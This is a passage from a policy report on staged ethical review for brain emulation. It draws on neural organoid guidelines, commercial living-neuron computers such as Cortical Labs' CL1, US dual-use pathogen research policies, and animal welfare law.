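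According to the same note, ethical issues may arise as organoids mature for longer or as researchers combine several of them. But it gives no size, age or behaviour that would move an organoid into a stricter category. The society's 2025 update changed only the section on embryo models, according to ISSCR (2025), so the rule for organoids still dates from 2021, before the four-part assembloid and the rat transplants.

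The update also widened the contrast between the two fields. Embryo models now need a committee's approval and a defined end point, whereas neural organoids have no time limit, so one can stay in culture for five years. The difference has a rationale, since people object to embryo models partly because of what an embryo could become, while the main worry about organoids in a dish is what they might feel. But it means that the guidelines apply their strictest time controls to the tissue less likely to contain a working neural circuit.

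The review required for transplants depends on whether the animal has been born. Transplanting human neural cells into an animal after birth falls under Category 1A, although an animal research committee with added stem cell expertise must review the work. Putting human stem cells into an animal embryo or fetus in the womb requires Category 2 approval. An inspector can easily check when the cells went in, but timing is a poor guide to how human the brain becomes, because transplants before or after birth could both produce an animal with a largely human cortex.

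The conditions for transplants into animals are more useful for designing emulation checkpoints. Researchers must first record how ordinary animals behave, then run small pilot studies, watch for departures from normal behaviour and keep reporting to a committee that can change the experiment or withdraw animals. An emulation project could meet similar conditions, using recordings from the living animal as the baseline.

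### What the National Academies found in 2021

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government, carried out the first large official study of the subject. The National Institutes of Health and the Dana Foundation, a charity that funds neuroscience, paid for it. They asked the study's committee, among other things, how large or complex an organoid would have to be to attain awareness, and told it to report findings but make no recommendations.

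The National Academies committee judged it "extremely unlikely" that organoids would be capable of awareness, emotion or pain in the foreseeable future. It concluded that they had no more moral standing than other human neural tissue in a dish, but that scientists should revisit this regularly as organoids became more complex. The *Findings of the Committee* give no numerical threshold for stricter review.

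The committee also found no way to test the judgment. Researchers can record an organoid's electrical activity, but they can't tell from the recordings alone whether it is conscious or in pain. Most existing methods depend on watching how a whole animal behaves. The committee therefore based its confidence on anatomy, specifically the brain regions and circuits that organoids lacked. That confidence should shrink as laboratories add regions and circuits. Transplants are easier to assess, because researchers can compare the host with an ordinary member of its species.

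The committee thought existing oversight could deal with many of the concerns that current and near-future work raised, and that organoids would need no additional oversight until they became "significantly more complex", a phrase it did not define. It found the US system for overseeing animal research well developed, but noted that some animal care committees might lack independent expertise in neural transplants or in interpreting the behaviour that follows them.

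The committee was more concerned that nobody was reviewing the field as a whole. Animal care committees review one project at a time, and no national body in the United States was responsible for reviewing emerging science more broadly. Some future work, including more complex organoids and transplants into primates, would benefit from wider discussion, preferably at national level. The finding that oversight was adequate therefore depended on someone noticing when organoids had become significantly more complex, but no official body had that job.

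### The triggers proposed at Asilomar

More than 70 scientists, ethicists, patient advocates, journalists and others met at Asilomar from 10 to 12 November 2025. Sergiu Pașca, a Stanford neuroscientist who helped to pioneer organoids and assembloids, and Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor, organised the meeting. The report came out in September 2026, the same month that Pașca and his colleagues published the mouse study.

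Several participants wanted monitoring to begin while the risk was still theoretical. They proposed these elements:

- Scientists would benchmark organoids against animals, asking whether an organoid's complexity approaches that of a simple animal with evident sentience.
- They would track particular capabilities, such as sustained oscillations (rhythmic waves of activity across many neurons), responses to stimuli, and signs that the tissue represents its own internal state.
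- Theorists would work out more clearly how neural organisation relates to the capacities that matter morally.
- Guidance would define which combinations of size, complexity and function should make ethical review mandatory.

Several of these triggers have arguably been met individually. Some organoids have more neurons than a bee. A team reported oscillations in organoids in 2019, and organoids connected to retinal tissue have responded to light. Yet hardly anyone thinks these organoids were sentient. Oscillations are weak evidence of experience because they occur in the brains of species from flies to humans, and also in people under deep anaesthesia. Responding to light is weak evidence too, since cameras also do it.

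Combinations of criteria look more promising. A rule could, for example, ignore neuron count in an isolated organoid but require review once a team connects a million-neuron organoid to sensory input and lets it act on that input. Each part of that rule is fairly easy to check. But someone would still have to choose the million-neuron threshold and justify it to a laboratory that has a promising drug and an organoid with 1.1 million neurons.

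### Why the thresholds stayed undefined

Participants thought it impossible to assess organoids for consciousness without an agreed theory of it. This is one reason the report leaves the thresholds, and what should follow from crossing them, to continuing academic work. Practical guidelines on matters such as donor consent and animal welfare would go ahead in the meantime.

The other reason was medical. *Building a framework for oversight of neural organoid and assembloid research* (Collins, 2026) reports a broad feeling at the meeting that the field was moving too fast for "bright lines" or prohibitions, which might hold back treatments. Patient advocates said they did not want research to slow down, but they also wanted oversight strong enough to prevent an ethical failure that could derail it. A cautious rule based on a mistaken guess about sentience would harm families living with severe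 autism or Rett syndrome.

This is a strong argument against a ban but a weaker one against a trigger for review, because most projects that crossed the threshold would presumably go ahead after a committee reviewed them. Regulators could also label the threshold provisional and change it on a fixed schedule. The better objection is that a crude threshold would cover too much research. Hundreds of laboratories now grow organoids, and a rule based on neuron count alone would send routine drug tests to committees with no method for judging them.

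Waiting for guidelines is also a problem because experiments continue in the meantime. The report recommends taking two to three years to produce an initial working draft. One participant pointed out that the ISSCR has substantially revised its own guidelines only three times in 18 years. Montojo, the Dana Foundation's president, wrote in October 2026 that the mouse study made the questions about review more immediate, including when a study calls for expertise beyond a committee's usual scope. The National Academies had raised that question five years earlier.

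### The Nuffield Council's hallmarks of sentience

The Nuffield Council's 2026 report covers the United Kingdom, where no regulator is clearly responsible for organoids. The Human Tissue Act 2004 does not apply to material that scientists create from human cells outside the body. Emily Jackson, a law professor at the London School of Economics, led the Council's working group of eight, which included Madeline Lancaster, lead author of the 2013 study that introduced neural organoids.

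The group defined sentience as the capacity to experience feelings such as pain, pleasure, sadness or joy. It found no agreed features of anatomy or function that would identify a sentient brain, but it did find a useful precedent in animal welfare. A team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch had assessed octopuses, crabs and their relatives against eight criteria covering nervous systems and behaviour. The team argued that uncertainty about sentience should not delay proportionate protection, and its work influenced Britain's decision to protect these animals by law. An organoid in a dish, however, could meet few behavioural criteria.

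The group therefore listed features that might make an organoid what Birch calls a "sentience candidate", a being that might realistically be sentient. One is biological complexity comparable to that of a human or a legally protected animal. Others include a connection to a biological or computer system that lets the organoid interact with its surroundings, and implantation into an animal embryo. The group also listed the purpose of the experiment, such as enhancing an animal's cognition or reproducing responses to pain.

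Unlike the National Academies' findings and the Asilomar list, the last two kinds of feature give reviewers something they can identify in a research plan before the experiment starts, without a theory of consciousness. They would also apply to emulation with little change, since a plan will normally show whether a team means to connect a model to a body in a closed loop, or to model pain. A team could describe its purpose in vaguer terms, so a rule based on purpose would need to be backed up by one based on what the team builds.

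The group intended its list as a starting point and wanted researchers, funders, patients and the public to help turn it into guidance. An indicator on the final list would prompt closer ethical scrutiny, without implying that the research was wrong or should stop.

The report also mentions simpler proposals. Birch and Heather Browning have suggested regulating organoids under animal research law, and Julian Koplin and Julian Savulescu have suggested regulating them by the fetal age they resemble. Fetal age has the same weakness as a day limit for embryo models, though it is attractive because it seems countable. An organoid may match a fetus of a certain age in its cell types while lacking most of that fetus's brain.

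China has written the most specific rules. Its April 2025 guidelines call for specialised ethics committees and for several methods of monitoring organoids for signs of consciousness, including recordings of electrical activity. But according to a published English commentary that the Nuffield Council on Bioethics relied on, the guidelines set no numerical thresholds.

### Why the Council called legislation premature

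The working group advised against a new statute for now. It considered organoids to be models of the brain and its parts, too simple to suggest any capacity for sentience, and knew of no other evidence that they needed legal protection. It also worried that, because Parliament changes statutes slowly, a law written for today's organoids could soon be out of date or miss a closely related technology.

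The group recognised that if regulation were delayed, an alarming experiment could damage public trust and lead to a hurried, badly designed law. So it asked the government to prepare options now for regulating emerging biotechnologies that ministers could use quickly if evidence of sentience appeared.

That plan depends on someone noticing the evidence, and nobody currently has a full picture of the field. UK researchers don't have to register basic organoid research, even with their own institutions. A working group at Asilomar made the same complaint about the field worldwide. The Council's report recommends that universities and companies log every organoid project and update the entry when plans change. It also asks tissue banks, funders and regulators to discuss how to collect the data nationally.

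No existing body is an obvious choice to run a national register, and without legislation nobody could require researchers to contribute to it. The Council wants to legislate only when monitoring shows a need, but complete monitoring may itself need legislation. A narrow law that only required registration could resolve this. The evidence that organoids are not sentient is a good reason to avoid licensing, but a much weaker objection to registration.

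On 29 October 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics announced a Stakeholder Alliance to write UK guidance on neural organoid research, as its report had recommended. According to the Council's *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed* (2026), the members include the Human Tissue Authority, the Health Research Authority, the British Neuroscience Association and the Home Office unit that regulates animal research. The guidance will probably cover consent, animal welfare and a shared understanding of sentience in organoids. The alliance will also consider organoids combined with computers.

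Several members already regulate or supply organoid researchers, so the guidance could reach many laboratories through them. It may have less influence on private companies. According to the Council's report, more of the research is moving to firms that may have no established ethics review, and some of them already sell access to living neurons as computing hardware.

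## What does the sale of computers made of living neurons show about staged review?

Since 2025 the Melbourne company Cortical Labs has sold a computer that contains living human neurons. Biocomputing uses living neurons as hardware, whereas neuromorphic chips imitate neurons in silicon. The company went from a published experiment to a product in under two and a half years. Its work progressed from neurons in a dish to neurons in a closed loop to a product with paying customers, which is the kind of progression that staged review would govern.

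### How a neuron-based computer works

The neurons grow on a multielectrode array, a chip covered in tiny electrodes. According to Scientific American, the electrodes both stimulate the cells and record their activity. Software turns events in a game into electrical pulses and the neurons' firing into moves. Each move changes the pulses that follow.

In *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) connected neurons on a chip to the arcade game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to hit a ball. Eight electrodes formed a "sensory" area. The choice of electrode indicated the ball's height, and the pulse rate, from 4 to 40 per second, gave further information about its position. The software monitored other fixed regions of the chip, moving the paddle up when neurons fired in one region and down when they fired in another.

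The cells had no reason to hit the ball, so the team supplied feedback. After a hit, every electrode delivered the same brief burst. After a miss, the cells received four seconds of random pulses before the ball set off again in a random direction. The team based this on the free energy principle, a theory that self-organising systems act to make their surroundings more predictable. If the theory is right, the neurons should settle into firing patterns that avoid the random pulses. The team also acknowledged a simpler possibility, that regular bursts strengthen whichever connections were active and random pulses disrupt them.

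### What the Pong experiment found

The team put about 800,000 mouse cells or a million human cells on each array and ran 399 sessions of 20 minutes. The control sessions used arrays without cells, living cultures that received no information about the ball, or a simulated paddle driven by random noise. Only the cultures that received information about the ball improved between the first five minutes and the last fifteen, and by the end their average rallies were longer than those of every control group.

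The improvement was statistically clear but modest. The human cultures began by playing worse than the empty arrays, so part of their gain was catching up. On long rallies, which the team defined as those with more than three hits, the human cultures finished ahead of only the noise-driven paddle. They also did not reliably retain what they had learned from one day to the next.

A further experiment of 486 sessions tested the effect of the feedback. When the ball simply bounced back after a miss, the cultures did not learn, even though they still received its position. Feedback on their misses therefore seems to have mattered more than information about the ball's position. The team cautioned that the conditions also differed in the pattern of stimulation, so this conclusion is tentative.

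Later work strengthens the case for learning, but much of it comes from the same company. *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency* (2024) compared the Pong cultures with programs that learn from rewards, and found the cultures competitive when practice was scarce. In *Embodied Neurocomputation* (2026), a collaboration between Cortical Labs and Honda's European research institute, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues had cultures follow a scent-like trail across a simulated grid. They tried about 1,300 ways of translating signals between software and cells, over 4,000 hours, and found 12 that consistently produced learning. With those 12, the cultures beat a standard learning program that had the same amount of practice. Software can usually practise far more than that easily, so the result shows that the cultures learned efficiently, not that they are more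 capable. Because the search kept fewer than one setting in a hundred, some of the 12 may have done well by chance, which is a reason for an outside laboratory to repeat the work.

### The dispute over "sentience"

The Pong paper's title claimed that the neurons "exhibit sentience". Kagan and colleagues defined the word as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, which does not require feeling. *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* notes that some writers count anything that responds to stimuli as sentient, including plants, while others require good or bad experiences.

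Thirty researchers objected in a letter to the journal that had published the experiment. The letter, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), described a "widespread negative reaction" among scientists. One expert who commented for the Science Media Centre (2022) had already called the results simple circuit responses and not "SciFi style intelligence in a dish". The Pong team replied that it had tried not to oversell the work, and invited others to help agree on standard terms.

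The critics were right to object to the word "sentience", because most readers take it to mean feeling, and the experiment did not test for feeling. A rule requiring review of "sentient" systems would have covered this experiment under the paper's definition but under almost no one else's. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics reports that some scientists fear exaggerated claims will lead to sweeping restrictions on all organoid research. A company can have reasons both to make such claims and to avoid them, since a claim that attracts customers may also attract regulators. Reviewers of emulations would face similar disagreement over the meaning of a word like "uploaded".

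### From the dish to the shop

Cortical Labs showed 30 units of its first product, the CL1, at a trade fair in Spain in March 2025, according to Capital Brief's *Cortical Labs' push to commercialise biological computing*. The machine costs about $35,000. It keeps 800,000 human neurons alive on a chip for up to six months, according to Neowin's *This is an actual "living" computer, sort of*.

Customers can also rent neurons. The Swiss company FinalSpark charges about $1,000 a month for remote access to living cultures, which it offers free to some research groups. Users upload code that stimulates the tissue and receive its electrical responses in real time. *Cortical Labs CL1 commercial milestone after AUD $245k grant* (Tarre, 2026) reports that by April 2026 Cortical Labs had opened a cloud service to users worldwide and received a A$245,000 government grant to help it move from prototype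 to product.

The demonstrations soon became more ambitious. Early in 2026 the CL1 played the shooting game Doom (TechSpot, *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom*, 2026), months before hobbyists had fly connectomes playing it. In October the company showed neurons guiding a robot dog. *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs* (McRae, 2026) describes this and a University of Bristol experiment in which a robot scanned Braille letters and converted them into patterns of pulses for organoids. The title overstates the Braille result, because a machine-learning program identified the letters from the organoids' activity. Its accuracy was 61 per cent with one organoid and 83 per cent with several combined.

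Cortical Labs has also linked 15 CL1 machines, which divided tasks such as recognising symbols and did better together, according to Bronwyn Thompson's *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* (2026). In August a rack of 20 units began operating at the National University of Singapore's medical school, and the company runs 120 more in Melbourne.

A rule based on neuron count would be hard to apply to these machines. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) gives the Singapore rack 16 million neurons, or 800,000 per unit. Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) gives about 200,000 per unit, which would put the rack at 4 million. A regulator would have to settle such discrepancies and decide whether linked machines count as one system. With a threshold of a million neurons, a single CL1 would be exempt, but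 15 linked ones would be well over the threshold on either figure.

### Who reviews the work

Kagan's team had approval from an animal ethics committee for the mouse work in the Pong experiment, which involved killing pregnant mice and taking neurons from their embryos. For the human cells, the ethics statement cites Australia's national code on human research and a material transfer agreement, a contract governing the supply of cells. It names no committee that considered whether to put human neurons in a closed loop. A committee may have considered this without the paper mentioning it, but the documented approval covered only the source of the mouse cells, not what either kind of cell would then do.

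University customers usually have ethics committees, but these are a poor fit for research on cultured neurons. According to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, one kind of committee in the United States reviews research on people and another reviews research on animals, and cultured neurons are neither. Some universities also have stem cell committees, but the main international guidelines exempt neural organoids in a dish from specialised review, and a flat layer of neurons is simpler than an organoid.

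Private customers may have no review committee. FinalSpark does not require users to disclose how they intend to use its organoids. On its home page, Cortical Labs offers its technology to "anyone" and promises cloud access without a specialised laboratory. The page does not mention ethics review or vetting of buyers, although the terms of sale may add conditions.

### What organoid intelligence promised

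In 2023 Lena Smirnova, Thomas Hartung and colleagues set out a research programme called organoid intelligence, which aimed to build biological computers from brain organoids. They proposed "embedded ethics", in which ethicists would work alongside the scientists from the start, and the concerns of researchers and the public would inform the design of experiments. The companion Baltimore Declaration called on scientists to pursue the field while addressing its ethical implications.

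In August 2024 the US National Science Foundation announced $14 million for bioengineered systems and ethical biocomputing research. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics cites this funding as a sign of growing investment.

Embedded ethics can improve an experiment before anyone runs it, which a committee that sees only the finished plan can rarely do. But an ethicist inside a project can raise a concern without having the power to stop the work, and may depend on the project for a salary. A voluntary programme also cannot bind a company that has not joined it, or that company's customers.

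### Donors who never imagined this use

Both human cell lines in the Pong experiment came from the foreskins of newborn boys, so any consent must have come from their parents. The CL1's neurons come from adult donors' skin or blood. Laboratories turned all these ordinary cells into neurons, which the donors or their parents may not have known was possible.

Donors usually give generic consent, which covers a broad range of unspecified research. Stem cell lines can last indefinitely, so a consent form that was reasonable when someone signed it may later cover uses nobody had thought of. Participants at the 2025 Asilomar conference on organoids singled out biocomputing as a use some donors might object to. Some might have religious objections to creating "artificial life", and others might think it undignified to turn human neural tissue into computer parts. The participants did not agree on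 a solution, according to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute.

One option is dynamic consent, which lets donors update their choices as new uses appear. But it is expensive, and some donors don't want to be contacted again. Banks do not routinely keep the information needed to trace donors, and a right to withdraw may be of little use once a laboratory has turned the cells into a product. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommends that consent forms mention organoids wherever their use is realistically foreseeable, which would help new donors but not people whose cells are already in use.

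A neuron grown from someone's skin carries that person's genes but none of the wiring that experience left in their brain. A detailed emulation of a human brain would copy that wiring, possibly including memories, so generic consent to "research" would be much harder to defend than it is for donated skin cells. The consent question does not arise for mice or flies, because nobody can ask them.

### Did any gate operate?

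An animal committee and a supply contract covered the first stage, getting the cells. There is no sign of a checkpoint at the next two stages, when the cells entered a closed loop and when the company began selling computers made with them. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2026) identifies an earlier commercial platform, NeuroRighter, that could also run cultures in a closed loop, so a checkpoint for closed loops would have needed to exist well before Pong made them famous.

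The case against sentience in organoids applies even more strongly to a flat layer of neurons, so regulators had a fair reason not to spend time requiring permission for the CL1. This is a weaker defence of the process, because no outside body had to make that judgment, and none would automatically reconsider it if a company replaced its flat cultures with large assembloids. A short notification at the first closed loop, and another at the first sale, would have taken Cortical Labs little effort and left a record for later reviewers.

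### What carries over to emulation

Of the triggers for review, the closed loop carries over best to brain emulation, because an inspector can check whether a system's output changes its next input without settling what the system feels. The training method carries over too. DishBrain learned from a signal that its cells changed their activity to avoid. That signal is harmless if nothing feels it, but an emulated mouse trained the same way might have working copies of the circuits that make such signals unpleasant.

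Lessons about scale don't transfer as well to emulations. Living neurons work only in real time, so Zhou and colleagues needed thousands of hours to search 1,300 settings. An emulation team could test all of those settings at once on copies, so a rule that counted projects or neurons but not runs would miss most of any suffering.

Emulations are also harder to control at the source. Biological computers depend on cell banks, specialised machines and tissue that dies within months, so a supplier can make review a condition of delivery. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics wants British tissue banks to refuse overseas requests for uses that would be unlawful or breach accepted ethical standards in the UK. No supplier could refuse access to a published connectome in this way. The closest equivalent for emulations is control over remote access. A company that rents out neurons can log what its users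 run, and a cloud provider hosting an emulation too large for a laptop could be required to do the same.

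## What can tiered review of dual-use research teach?

Dual-use research of concern is legitimate research whose results could readily be misused to cause serious harm. The standard example is an experiment that makes a germ more dangerous to understand it. The United States has reviewed such work since 2012 and has rewritten the rules several times. The most useful version as a model for brain emulation is a two-tier policy from May 2024. It was never properly tested because the White House ordered its replacement the day before it was due to take effect.

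### From seven experiments to a federal policy

In testimony to the US Senate, Parker (2024) starts his history of American oversight with a 2004 report on biotechnology and terrorism, usually called the Fink report after the geneticist Gerald Fink, who led the National Research Council committee that wrote it. The report named seven "experiments of concern", which would make a vaccine ineffective, create resistance to useful drugs, make a microbe more virulent, help it spread, let it infect new hosts, help it escape detection, or make it usable as a weapon. The government then set up a National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which could advise on research but not forbid it.

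The board's hardest case came in 2011, after teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. H5N1 has killed a large share of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads from one person to another. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects, yet the board examined them only after the teams had sent their papers to journals. In December 2011, the board advised the journals to leave out key details. It reversed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared that year.

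The first federal policy, *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012), came out in the same month as the board's reversal and set up regular review of federally funded or conducted work with certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. A 2014 policy gave universities their own duties, and a 2017 framework added a special review for potential pandemic pathogens. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the 2012 publications prompted the policies on enhanced pathogens.

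### How the 2024 policy was meant to work

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) merged three earlier policies into a single two-tier procedure.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Material | An agent or toxin on a published list, or a human pathogen that needs high containment | Any pathogen likely to spread uncontrollably in people and make them seriously ill, or one that the work may turn into such a pathogen |
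| Expected result | One of nine, such as greater virulence or resistance to treatment | One of four, such as easier spread between people |
| Judgment | Could someone misuse the results, with little or no modification, to do serious harm? | Could the resulting pathogen threaten public health, health systems or national security? |
| Final decision | The funding agency | The funding agency, after a panel in its parent department has reviewed the project |
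| Progress reports | Yearly | Twice a year |

The lead scientist first checks the material against the list and the likely results against the outcomes. A result counts as likely if experts would give it a non-trivial chance of happening, which leaves out results that are possible but highly unlikely. The scientist flags any match in the grant application. The agency then judges the proposal's scientific merit, and contacts the university about the risks only if it is considering funding the work. This order avoids risk reviews of projects that would not be funded anyway.

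Next, a university committee of at least five people checks the scientist's assessment and decides the category. Members who are involved in the project or have a direct financial interest in it must recuse themselves. The committee and the scientist weigh the risks against the benefits and draft a mitigation plan, which covers how the team will do the work and communicate the results. Before the flagged experiments can start, the agency has to find that the benefits justify the risks and approve the plan.

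A Category 2 project undergoes a stricter review. Members of the department's panel may not report directly to the head of the body that would fund the work, and they must be satisfied that no safer method would answer the question equally well. If a project in either tier produces an unexpected result that might fall within the policy, the scientist must stop and go through the assessment.

A university that ignored the policy could lose federal money for its other life sciences research as well as for the project. The government had to review the policy at least every four years, but it kept the full list of agents in separate guidance that it could update more often.

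### The 2025 order and the rules now in force

Universities had already prepared for the 2024 policy when President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order directed officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), criticised the policy for relying on self-reporting.

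The replacement took more than 14 months. In the meantime, NIH withdrew its 2024 framework and, on 18 June 2025, gave institutions until the end of the month to search their projects for dangerous "gain-of-function" research (experiments that give a pathogen new properties), according to Elliott (2025). Forty projects were suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to a Chinese report on the dispute, Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and the 2024 policy had deliberately left the bacterium off its Category 1 list.

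*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July 2026, sets the rules now in force. It replaces the 2024 policy, according to a page of the same title (2026) from ASPR, the federal health preparedness office. The new rules drop the list of agents and cover any biological agent whose study might produce one of seven outcomes and cause "significant negative societal consequences". Research that aims at such an outcome, or runs a substantial risk of it, can no longer receive federal money. If the outcome is only a possibility, a single independent body reviews the project to check that it falls outside the ban.

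Scientists must now attest in writing to their own assessments, and their institutions must certify them. The independent body may audit up to 25 per cent of the "no" answers each year. Violators can lose current funding and be barred from federal life sciences money for up to five years.

The 2026 policy has no track record either, because much of it is still being set up. The review body was due within 90 days (mid-October) and agency guidance within 120 (mid-November), while universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects NIH had already paused will stay paused until the agency has set its own requirements.

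### Weaknesses and the case for the defence

The White House's complaint about self-reporting also applies to its own policy, because scientists still make the first assessment of their work. This is hard to avoid, since nobody else knows the planned experiment well enough at that stage. The audits are an improvement, but even at the maximum audit rate, a false "no" would have only a one in four chance of being audited in a given year.

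Honest reporting has also become riskier for scientists. Under the 2024 policy, committee members had to understand that placing a project in either category did not necessarily mean it should stop. Now the worst class is banned, so an honest answer can end a project. Some scientists will be tempted to understate the dangers of their work, although the five-year penalty discourages this.

Another complaint is that review catches very little. The federal panel created in 2017 examined only a handful of projects in its first five years, and *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens*, written while the government was reviewing its rules in 2022, found "substantial gaps" in the 2012 and 2017 frameworks. Defenders can reply that few projects are dangerous. The Center for Health Security (2025), which called the 2024 policy a strong step, points out that "gain of function" includes much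 research that is not high risk. The number of cases doesn't show whether review is missing projects, because nobody knows how many there should have been. Random audits of the "no" answers would give an estimate, which may be the best reason to do them.

The tuberculosis suspensions suggest the opposite failure. With no list to narrow the search and heavy penalties for missing something, institutions and officials have reason to stop too much research. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, found some promising measures in the 2025 order but warned in *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* that the order also threatened research that protects people.

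Critics also find the new wording vague. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter control, told reporters that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins thinks it is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. ASPR calls the policy a "single, clear standard", but the policy's definition of serious consequences includes trade losses in an agricultural commodity.

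There is still a good argument for judging research by outcomes, because a list can contain only dangers that someone has already thought of. The 2026 policy covers the creation of "mirror organisms", microbes built from mirror-image versions of biological molecules. Nobody has made one, so a list of known agents would probably miss them.

The system's most serious limit is its reach. The 2026 rules require universities with federal grants to report risky work even when others fund it, but they only "strongly" encourage institutions without federal money to follow the same procedures, so researchers can avoid the rules by working at a privately funded institution. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require legislation. Still, a condition on grants can take effect without waiting for Congress and covers most academic laboratories.

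Officials have come closest to fixing late review, the failure in the H5N1 case. Both recent policies put the main decision before the money is paid. Journals still matter because they may see work that no funder saw, but by then they can only limit who learns the result.

### A cheap screen, then expert judgment

The order of steps in the 2024 procedure is the part most worth copying. A list that anyone can check clears most projects first, so experts can focus on the few whose likely outcome needs judgment. For emulation, a team could fill in a short form giving the species, the share of the nervous system it would copy, and whether the data came from an identifiable person. If nothing on the form matched the list, the team would file it and carry on. Otherwise, a committee would assess what the work was likely to produce.

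Without a list of work that requires review, every fly project would need a debate about what it might lead to, as tuberculosis projects did in 2025. But if the list were the only test, a team could avoid review by building something not foreseen when the list was written. Emulation reviewers could also copy the separate list that officials update often, the audits of "no" answers, and the rule that only flagged experiments have to wait.

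Checkpoints for brain emulation could not copy how these policies treat computer models. The 2024 policy offered only voluntary guidance on computational work. The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. According to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), an official group will monitor the use of AI in biology instead. This makes some sense for pathogens, because a digital design infects nobody until a laboratory builds it, and a federally funded plan to build it triggers review. But an emulation has no later physical stage, so a review triggered only by such a stage would miss any harm caused by running the model.

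### Which emulation outputs could harm other people?

An emulation cannot infect anyone, so most of the danger to others comes from who holds the data and how they use it. A fly or worm emulation poses almost no danger, and there is no security reason to restrict access to the maps that hobbyists have been downloading. Brain data can also have military and political uses, which the Human Brain Project, a large European research programme, examined in an opinion on dual use.

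A detailed scan of an identifiable person would be far more sensitive. If it were good enough to run, it might contain memories the person had never shared, including other people's secrets. The donor could consent for themselves but not for the friends and relatives they remember. If the scan were stolen, the donor could not change their brain as they would a password. Today's human brain maps are far too small to reveal memories, but scans can last for decades, and someone may later read far more from them than their makers could.

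The theft of a working copy of a person would be worse. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain* reports Sandberg's concerns that digital minds could lack privacy, be copied illegally and be edited or erased at will. A thief could question the copy, use it to impersonate the original, or run many copies as unpaid workers. The victims would include the person copied, anyone deceived by the impersonation, and the copies themselves if they could feel.

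In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argued that the danger brain emulation poses to society as a whole depends in large part on computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their processor time, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between states if processor time is easy to steal, presumably because thieves could then run minds on other people's machines. Openness would make emulation technology safer if computers are secure, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively favoured open methods and open-source code.

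Openness is a reasonable default for methods and animal data, but the case for it is much weaker for scans of people. Even if most computers were secure, a single careless holder could leak a scan, and nobody could recall it. A project can publish its code and still keep its donors' scans private. At a checkpoint for human data, reviewers could therefore ask where the scan will be stored, who can copy it and what happens to it if the company fails.

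In the same paper, Eckersley and Sandberg argued that emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, since slower processors would make its effects more gradual. If they are right, gates that delay emulation would make it less safe. But their argument concerns human emulations that could transform an economy. Human emulation may take decades, so a few months' review of a mouse project would matter little. The argument is stronger against a long moratorium.

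### Protecting the public or the subject

Dual-use review protects the public from a project, whereas welfare review would protect the emulation. The two can call for opposite measures. The 2024 policy required institutions to ensure that dangerous agents were destroyed once nobody needed them, which is sensible for a virus, but deleting an emulation that might be sentient could be morally wrong. Tight secrecy, a common security measure, would also make it harder for outsiders to check how a team was treating the emulation.

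The reviewers would need different knowledge too. The independent body created in 2026 must include experts in ethics and in fields from microbiology to law enforcement, but it need not include experts in animal behaviour or consciousness. The dual-use rules also have no equivalent of the principle of analogy in Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), which assumes that emulated animals can suffer.

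A project can also pass a security review and fail a welfare review, or the reverse. A security panel would quickly approve a mouse emulation trained with simulated pain, because it would not threaten the public. A stored scan of a dead person's brain that nobody ever runs would raise no concern about suffering, but it could expose the secrets of people that person knew.

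## Do animal welfare laws and animal care committees cover emulated animals?

No animal welfare law protects an emulated animal. If a team trained an emulated mouse with simulated pain, the animal care committee that must approve its institution's animal experiments would have no authority over the work, because the laws it applies protect living creatures of listed kinds. Those laws do govern how the team treats the real mouse whose brain it copies.

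### What counts as an animal

The United States has two main sets of federal rules. The first, the Animal Welfare Act (U.S. Code, *Title 7—Agriculture*), protects "any live or dead" dog, cat, monkey, guinea pig, hamster, rabbit or other warm-blooded animal that officials determine is being used for research. It excludes rats, mice and birds bred for research. The word "dead" does not extend the Act to emulations, because a file on a server is not a dead animal. The Act also defines a research facility as one that uses live animals.

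NIH's *Public Health Service Policy on Humane Care and Use of Laboratory Animals* (2015) applies to work that federal health agencies carry out or fund. It defines an animal as "any live, vertebrate animal" used in research, so it covers laboratory mice and rats.

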